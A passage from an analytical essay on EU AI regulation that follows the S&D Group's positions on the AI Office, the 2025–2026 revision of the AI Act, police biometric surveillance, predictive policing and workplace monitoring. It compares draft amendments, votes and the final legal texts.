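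The Parliament did not get this body in the negotiations with the Council. The final law has an AI Office, but the legal definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75* makes it a function of the Commission, and every reference to the office means the Commission. The office supervises general-purpose AI models, which developers can adapt to many tasks. National authorities enforce most of the other rules.

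The AI Board also returned, with one representative from each member state and an advisory role. The other bodies on Voss's list did not become full members. The agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity and the three standard-setting organisations received permanent seats in a separate advisory forum, together with representatives of business, civil society and universities. The forum has no supervisory powers, which limits companies' influence more clearly than Voss's enlarged board would have.

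The law therefore gave Voss a board and avoided the separate agency he had opposed. The S&D side got a central supervisor with its own specialists for the most widely used models, but not one independent of the Commission. The Commission also promotes investment in AI and conducts trade policy, so, unlike a separate agency, it may have reasons to avoid a conflict with a large foreign company. The Act's review clause requires the Commission to assess, in a report due by August 2029, how enforcement is organised and whether the EU needs an agency to correct any shortcomings.

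### The revision of 2025–2026

The Commission proposed changes to the AI Act alongside its GDPR proposals in November 2025. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, listed delays in applying the Act, including in designating national authorities. The proposal had several other purposes, such as giving companies more time to meet the rules on high-risk systems. But the delays also supported part of the case for central supervision, since a board cannot coordinate authorities that governments have not yet appointed.

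The S&D Group did not lead the negotiations this time. The two rapporteurs were Arba Kokalari of the EPP and Michael McNamara of Renew, according to Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026). The negotiations produced the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026.

The original Act already let the AI Office supervise an AI system when the same company had developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*. The revision makes this power exclusive and extends it to cases where the system and the model come from different companies in the same corporate group. The power also now covers AI systems that are, or form part of, one of the largest online platforms or search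 engines. A company that offers a chatbot built on its own model now answers to the AI Office for the chatbot too, while an unrelated business that uses the chatbot remains under national supervision.

National authorities still supervise several sensitive areas even when one company makes both the model and the system. These include critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, many regulated products such as medical devices and toys, and certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. These exceptions do not apply to AI on the largest platforms.

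Within its field, the AI Office has stronger powers than García del Blanco had asked for in 2021:

- It can open investigations on its own initiative or after a complaint, and order companies to give it access to their AI systems and explain them.
- Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. In some countries they need a court's permission first.
- It can fine companies, and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover until they comply.
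- It is responsible for checking high-risk systems in its field before they reach the market, where the law requires an outside assessment. Approved testing bodies do the checks on the Commission's behalf.

A national authority that suspects a violation can ask the AI Office to act. The office has four months to say whether it will, and must explain a refusal. This reduces the risk of 27 different interpretations, but a national regulator may have to wait for the Commission even when people in its own country are being harmed.

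Some of these powers resemble those in Kaili's amendment 835, in which she and her colleagues proposed that an agency carry out investigations after complaints and check sensitive uses. The revision, however, leaves the AI Office inside the Commission and does not change the review clause on a possible agency.

It also entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources", the request that had disappeared from the AIDA resolution. It specifies no amount, and the funding depends on the annual EU budget. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit evaluating AI models had 36 staff just before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to demand access to the most advanced models. Voss had worried about the cost of a new agency, but central supervision needs specialists whether or not the EU creates one.

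### How the S&D Group responded

The Parliament approved the revision on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* lists 114 S&D members in favour, 4 against and 11 abstaining. According to Szczepanski's *AI Omnibus* (2026), the French Socialists largely abstained. The revision would have passed even if every S&D member present had voted against it, with other votes unchanged.

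The vote is weak evidence of what members thought of the AI Office, because they had to accept or reject the whole agreement. The agreement postponed the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. It also banned AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. Pisonero Hernández reported in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that the Greens and The Left welcomed this ban but objected to reopening the Act at all. Renew and two groups on the far right wanted more simplification.

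In its October 2026 statement *S&Ds on AI governance*, the S&D Group described its role in the revision as opposing "deregulation disguised as simplification" and said it would fight any attempt to reopen the AI Act or the GDPR. Alex Agius Saliba, the vice-president who spoke for the group, had voted for the revision in June. His vote is compatible with the statement if he saw the final agreement as the best available limit on the Commission's plans, but he did not say so there. He demanded that companies stop policing themselves and that the Commission bring back its withdrawn proposal on liability for harm caused by AI, but he did not ask for an independent agency.

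## The dispute over surveillance in public places and at work

Less than a month before Voss published his draft, the Parliament adopted a resolution on the use of AI by police and courts. It was based on a report by Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian S&D member, according to the Parliament's *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police*. The Parliament called for a ban on biometric processing that leads to mass surveillance in public places. It also opposed predictive policing, the use of AI to forecast who will commit crimes or where. Voss listed the resolution among the reference documents at the top of his draft, but in paragraph 151 he asked for police to use real-time facial recognition "in select locations".

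### The resolution of October 2021

The resolution passed by 377 votes to 248, according to Computer Weekly's *MEPs approve report opposing certain uses of AI by police*. The S&D Group supported it and the EPP Group voted against.

According to Parltrack's summary, the Parliament asked for a moratorium rather than a permanent ban on police systems that identify people by their faces. The moratorium would last until technical standards fully respected fundamental rights, and it would exempt systems used only to identify victims of crime. The Parliament did want a permanent ban on automated recognition of other features in public places, such as gait, fingerprints, DNA and voice, and a ban on the use of private facial recognition databases such as Clearview AI's.

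A moratorium and a ban rest on different objections. The Parliament found that the systems misidentify women and members of ethnic minorities more often than others. If that is the main problem, better systems could eventually justify lifting a moratorium. But greater accuracy would also make the systems better at recording who attended a demonstration, so only a permanent ban would satisfy members who objected to that.

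The EPP Group tabled three amendments before the vote, and the Parliament rejected them all:

- Police could use predictive systems with "the utmost caution" and with safeguards against bias.
- Better technical standards and stronger democratic oversight would replace the moratorium.
- The Commission would stop funding only those mass surveillance projects that broke EU or national law. AI-enabled mass surveillance would remain possible when strictly necessary for very specific objectives, with a judge's prior approval and limits on place and time.

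In the debate on 4 October, Tom Vandenkendelaere of the EPP argued that organised crime, terrorism, money laundering and human trafficking were moving online, and that police needed AI to keep up. He said facial recognition in public places would make their work more targeted. He did not want to give police unlimited powers, but he thought it too easy to call for bans without considering the problems officers faced. His examples support some police uses of AI better than others. Software that traces payments can help against money laundering. A camera in a railway station could help find a trafficking victim or a wanted terrorist, but it does little about a crime committed online.

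Benifei replied for the S&D that biometric surveillance would undermine freedom of expression, association and movement. This argument applies even if the cameras are accurate, since people may stay away from a protest because they expect the cameras to recognise them. On predictive policing, he raised the risk of discrimination, the lack of evidence that the forecasts were accurate, and the presumption of innocence. He also criticised the proposed AI Act for letting the developers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance. Authorities might then discover a violation only after it had done irreparable damage.

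### Police and biometrics in Voss's draft

In his chapter on democracy, Voss complained that many policymakers argued for "categorical bans" without first analysing whether they were necessary and proportionate. He then listed what he saw as beneficial uses of biometrics, including searching databases of criminal suspects, identifying trafficking victims, keeping children away from pornography, punishing illegal parking and preventing welfare fraud.

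These uses carry very different risks. An age check concerns one person who wants access to a service. Remote biometric identification in a street can compare all passers-by, most of whom have done nothing to attract police attention, with a list of wanted people. Voss's list also includes both serious crimes and parking offences, although in paragraph 151 he asked for facial recognition only against serious crime.

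He went further in the same paragraph, writing that carefully developed algorithms "may provide a higher level of efficiency, neutrality and legal certainty" than human officers. Yet elsewhere in the draft he concluded that no algorithm was completely impartial, because algorithms learn discrimination from society. Both statements can be true if human officers are even more biased, but he offered no evidence that they are.

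He acknowledged serious wrongdoing within the EU, objected to private companies selling sensitive data they had collected, and rejected unrestricted large-scale scoring of citizens by public authorities. He also pointed out that EU companies had sold authoritarian governments biometric systems that would be illegal at home.

### The amendments

Nine S&D members, led by Benifei, proposed deleting paragraph 151 in amendment 1256. The Left, the Greens and eight Renew members proposed the same. In amendment 1264, Mikser and four colleagues proposed removing only the reference to real-time facial recognition. They kept Voss's praise for algorithms, including the claim that they could be more neutral than officers. Four of the five had also signed the proposal to delete the whole paragraph. As with the supervisory agency, the S&D members had therefore not agreed on a single position by the deadline.

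Two amendments to the paragraph called for a ban on biometric surveillance, and none of the S&D members signed either. One, from The Left, sought an EU-wide ban on real-time facial recognition for law enforcement and on automated recognition of other human features in public. In the other, two Greens, Patrick Breyer and Marcel Kolaja, joined two members of The Left in repeating the October demand for a ban on biometric processing that leads to mass surveillance. Deleting Voss's proposal did not commit the committee to prohibiting what he had proposed. The S&D members may have preferred to leave the question to the AI Act.

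S&D members went further on predictive policing. In amendment 1268, ten of them said that it violated the presumption of innocence in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and that the EU should not allow it. They also wanted human oversight of police AI and a right of appeal for people affected by its decisions.

In amendment 1263, Voss and his colleagues replaced paragraph 151. They too dropped the reference to facial recognition, but their new wording on how police could make the best use of AI would still have covered it. They also wrote that good algorithms would lead to greater neutrality, where Voss's draft had said they might. Their main argument against restrictions, in amendment 1269, was that organised criminals were becoming more violent, working across borders and gaining access to sophisticated technology. They wanted the law to classify police AI as high-risk and require safeguards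 instead of limiting its use. All these texts are in the European Parliament's published volume of amendments to the last part of the draft.

The European Parliament's *Amendements 556* (2021) contains the main proposals on surveillance in general. The table sets them beside the passages on policing.

| Voss's draft | S&D proposal | Adopted resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Police should use real-time facial recognition in select locations against serious crime (paragraph 151) | Delete the paragraph (1256), or delete only facial recognition (1264) | Police need to be able to identify and counter crime with the help of AI; no mention of facial recognition in this passage |
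| No separate paragraph on the misuse of AI by police | Human oversight, a right of appeal and no predictive policing (1268) | Human oversight and means of redress, but no call to end predictive policing |
| Authoritarian regimes use AI to spy on and rank citizens (paragraph 64) | Add mass surveillance and restrictions on movement, and criticise private as well as public use (565, 566) | Includes all these additions |
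| States rely on police and often unsupervised private companies to collect data (paragraph 63) | Name welfare and law enforcement as areas of wrongdoing, and criticise the use of poorly regulated private collectors (561) | A general warning that AI opens the way to mass surveillance and threatens privacy and data protection |

The S&D texts on paragraphs 63 and 64 also had weaknesses. In amendment 561, Benifei and his colleagues removed Voss's statement that governments relied heavily on the police to collect data and concentrated on private companies. In amendment 565, the same ten members left out his criticism of biometric exports. Leitão-Marques and five colleagues kept the criticism in amendment 566 and asked for a ban on the exports. The adopted resolution condemns the exports.

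In amendment 564, nine S&D members explained why public bodies might buy unsuitable systems even without intending to spy on anyone. Administrations lacked the staff, expertise and money to develop their own AI, so they turned to outside suppliers. They might then choose by price, paying less attention to reliability and data protection, or end up with software they had little control over.

The clearest warning about mass surveillance in the adopted text, which refers to processing information at an "unprecedented scale", is closest to amendment 557, by Jordan Bardella and three colleagues from the far-right Identity and Democracy group, rather than to any S&D proposal. Bardella's group also wrote that such surveillance could interfere with the sovereignty of states. The negotiators replaced the point about sovereignty with a reference to privacy and data protection, which the Greens had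 proposed in amendment 560.

### What Voss kept

The dispute over facial recognition remained unresolved into the spring. Mangin reported that in the February debate, Andrus Ansip of Renew wanted to leave law enforcement out of the report because the Parliament would discuss it separately.

The text on law enforcement broadly survived, as Bertuzzi said, but Voss kept less of it than Bertuzzi's account suggests. The adopted passage supports using AI against crime and recommends working with a United Nations crime research institute that has a partnership with Interpol, as Voss had proposed in amendment 1270. It omits his claim that algorithms could be more neutral than police officers. Its demands for human oversight and redress closely follow the first part of the S&D's amendment 1268.

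Leaving out facial recognition was also a smaller concession than it might seem, because Voss had already removed the phrase from his own preferred version in December, before the negotiations. Among the rewrites of paragraph 151, only those by two members of the European Conservatives and Reformists and by Sabrina Pignedoli kept it. By then, the negotiators' more important decision was to say nothing about the technology rather than call for a ban.

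In the resolution, Parliament warned of mass surveillance in general, criticised its use by authoritarian governments, and noted that collecting biometric data with AI could be harmful or beneficial. It neither repeated nor withdrew its October demands for a ban on biometric mass surveillance in public and a moratorium on police facial recognition, and the new resolution lists the October one among its reference documents. Both Benifei and Voss could therefore enter the AI Act negotiations without having to abandon anything they had endorsed in AIDA.

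### The two S&D statements

The day after the committee vote, the S&D Group said it had made sure that the text provided for AI that "works for people". Benifei spoke of a balance between competitiveness and citizens' rights, and said it would be unacceptable if digital surveillance and management by algorithm made working conditions worse. Neither he nor García del Blanco mentioned facial recognition.

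After the plenary vote in May, García del Blanco called the report "very balanced" in the S&D Group's *Artificial intelligence must benefit humans*, but said that employers should not be allowed to use AI-powered surveillance at work at all, because it harmed fundamental rights and mental health. Benifei wanted "at any price" to prevent Europe from becoming a surveillance society, and promised to keep fighting until biometric recognition in public and the surveillance of workers were no longer allowed.

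The adopted text supports the claim of balance on policing, since it includes both Voss's case for using AI and the S&D members' safeguards. It does not support the two bans. Benifei did not say that it did, and by promising to continue the fight he acknowledged that the group had not yet won them. The statement does not mention that the S&D members had declined to sign the amendments to paragraph 151 calling for a biometric ban, or that their objection to predictive policing had disappeared from the compromise.

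The statements also group very different practices together. A ban on "the surveillance of workers" could cover a camera used to assess an employee's mood, software that counts keystrokes, or a system that warns a lorry driver who is falling asleep. The group did not specify which practices it would ban, which was not necessary in a resolution, but Benifei had to do so in the AI Act.

### The biometric ban in the AI Act

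The Commission had already proposed banning police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, but with exceptions. Police could have used it to search for victims of crime, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and look for suspects in a long list of offences. The ban would not have applied to private companies, and police could still have identified people afterwards from recorded images, subject to the rules on high-risk systems.

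Benifei and Tudorache presented their draft report in April 2022, two weeks before the plenary vote on the AIDA resolution. They added predictive policing of individuals to the list of banned practices, so Benifei quickly regained what his group had lost in AIDA. They had not agreed on remote biometric identification, so they left the Commission's text on it unchanged, and each side had to pursue its position through amendments.

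| Stage | Real-time identification in public | Identification from recordings | Predictive policing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Banned for police, with exceptions | Allowed as high-risk | Allowed as high-risk |
| Benifei and Tudorache, April 2022 | No change | No change | Banned for individuals |
| S&D amendments, June 2022 | Banned without exceptions | Banned | Banned |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Banned without exceptions | Banned, except for police investigating a serious crime with a court's approval | Banned |
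| Final law, 2024 | Banned for police, with exceptions | Allowed as high-risk, with extra conditions for police | Banned only if based solely on profiling or personality traits |

In June 2022 the S&D members asked for a complete ban, which they had not requested in their AIDA amendments to paragraph 151. A year later the Parliament adopted most of it and rejected the EPP Group's attempt in plenary to restore exceptions for missing persons and terrorist threats. This was the S&D's greatest success on surveillance, and it went further than the October 2021 resolution, in which the Parliament had asked only for a moratorium on police facial recognition.

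The national governments did not accept it. Under the final law, police may use real-time identification in public places for three purposes:

- to search for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing persons;
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack;
- to locate or identify a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

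A court or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. In an urgent case police may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours, and must stop and delete the data if it is refused. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. Each country must pass its own law before its police can use any of the exceptions, and it may adopt stricter rules or keep a complete ban. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security.

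These conditions are close to the EPP's third amendment of October 2021, which included specific objectives, judicial approval and limits on place and time. They are much stricter than paragraph 151 of Voss's draft, whose only safeguards were the phrases "select locations" and "serious crimes". Benifei's long campaign for a complete ban probably helped narrow the exceptions but did not remove them.

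The exceptions also leave one of the opponents' arguments unanswered. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, warned at an event before the AIDA vote that remote identification needed a huge technical infrastructure, and that once it existed nobody would be able to stop it. To use remote identification to find a missing child within hours, police need cameras and software already installed. A judge can refuse a particular search, but the equipment remains, and a later government could try to widen its permitted uses.

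The compromise on predictive policing has a similar gap. The law bans predictions about a person based solely on profiling or personality traits, but police may still use AI to support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. The ban also does not cover forecasts about places.

### Surveillance at work

The two sides were closer on surveillance at work. Voss had written in paragraph 73 that he was concerned about "AI-fuelled surveillance" of employees, including those working from home, and had mentioned their privacy and dignity. But he had proposed no specific remedy, while the S&D's García del Blanco wanted to forbid the practice.

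The AI Act forbids only some AI surveillance at work. Employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons, which could include detecting a tired driver. The ban took effect in February 2025 and does not cover software that guesses a worker's mood from the wording of an email. The Parliament had also wanted to ban emotion recognition by police and border guards, but the final law treats those uses as high-risk instead.

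Systems used to recruit or dismiss people, allocate tasks according to their behaviour, or monitor their performance are also high-risk. An employer must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system. The Parliament's June 2023 position would also have required employers to consult workers' representatives with a view to reaching an agreement. Under the final text, a company can introduce monitoring software over a union's objections unless national law or a collective agreement prevents it. The Act allows countries to give workers stronger protection.

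The 2026 revision postponed the rules on high-risk systems at work to December 2027, so workers will have to wait even for the right to be informed. The two lead committees had supported the postponement by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*.

People who find work through apps, such as delivery riders, already have more protection in EU law under the Platform Work Directive of 2024. The Italian Socialist Elisabetta Gualmini was its rapporteur. The directive forbids platforms to process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, and requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close an account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

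In December 2025 the Parliament asked the Commission to propose similar rules for workers in general. It wanted employers to inform and consult workers about algorithmic management, and humans to make the final decision on matters such as hiring, dismissal and pay. It also wanted to ban employers from processing data on workers' emotional or psychological state, which would cover the email software that the AI Act leaves out. The rapporteur, Andrzej Buła of Poland, belonged to the EPP Group. The Commission does not have to propose such a law, but must explain why if it refuses.
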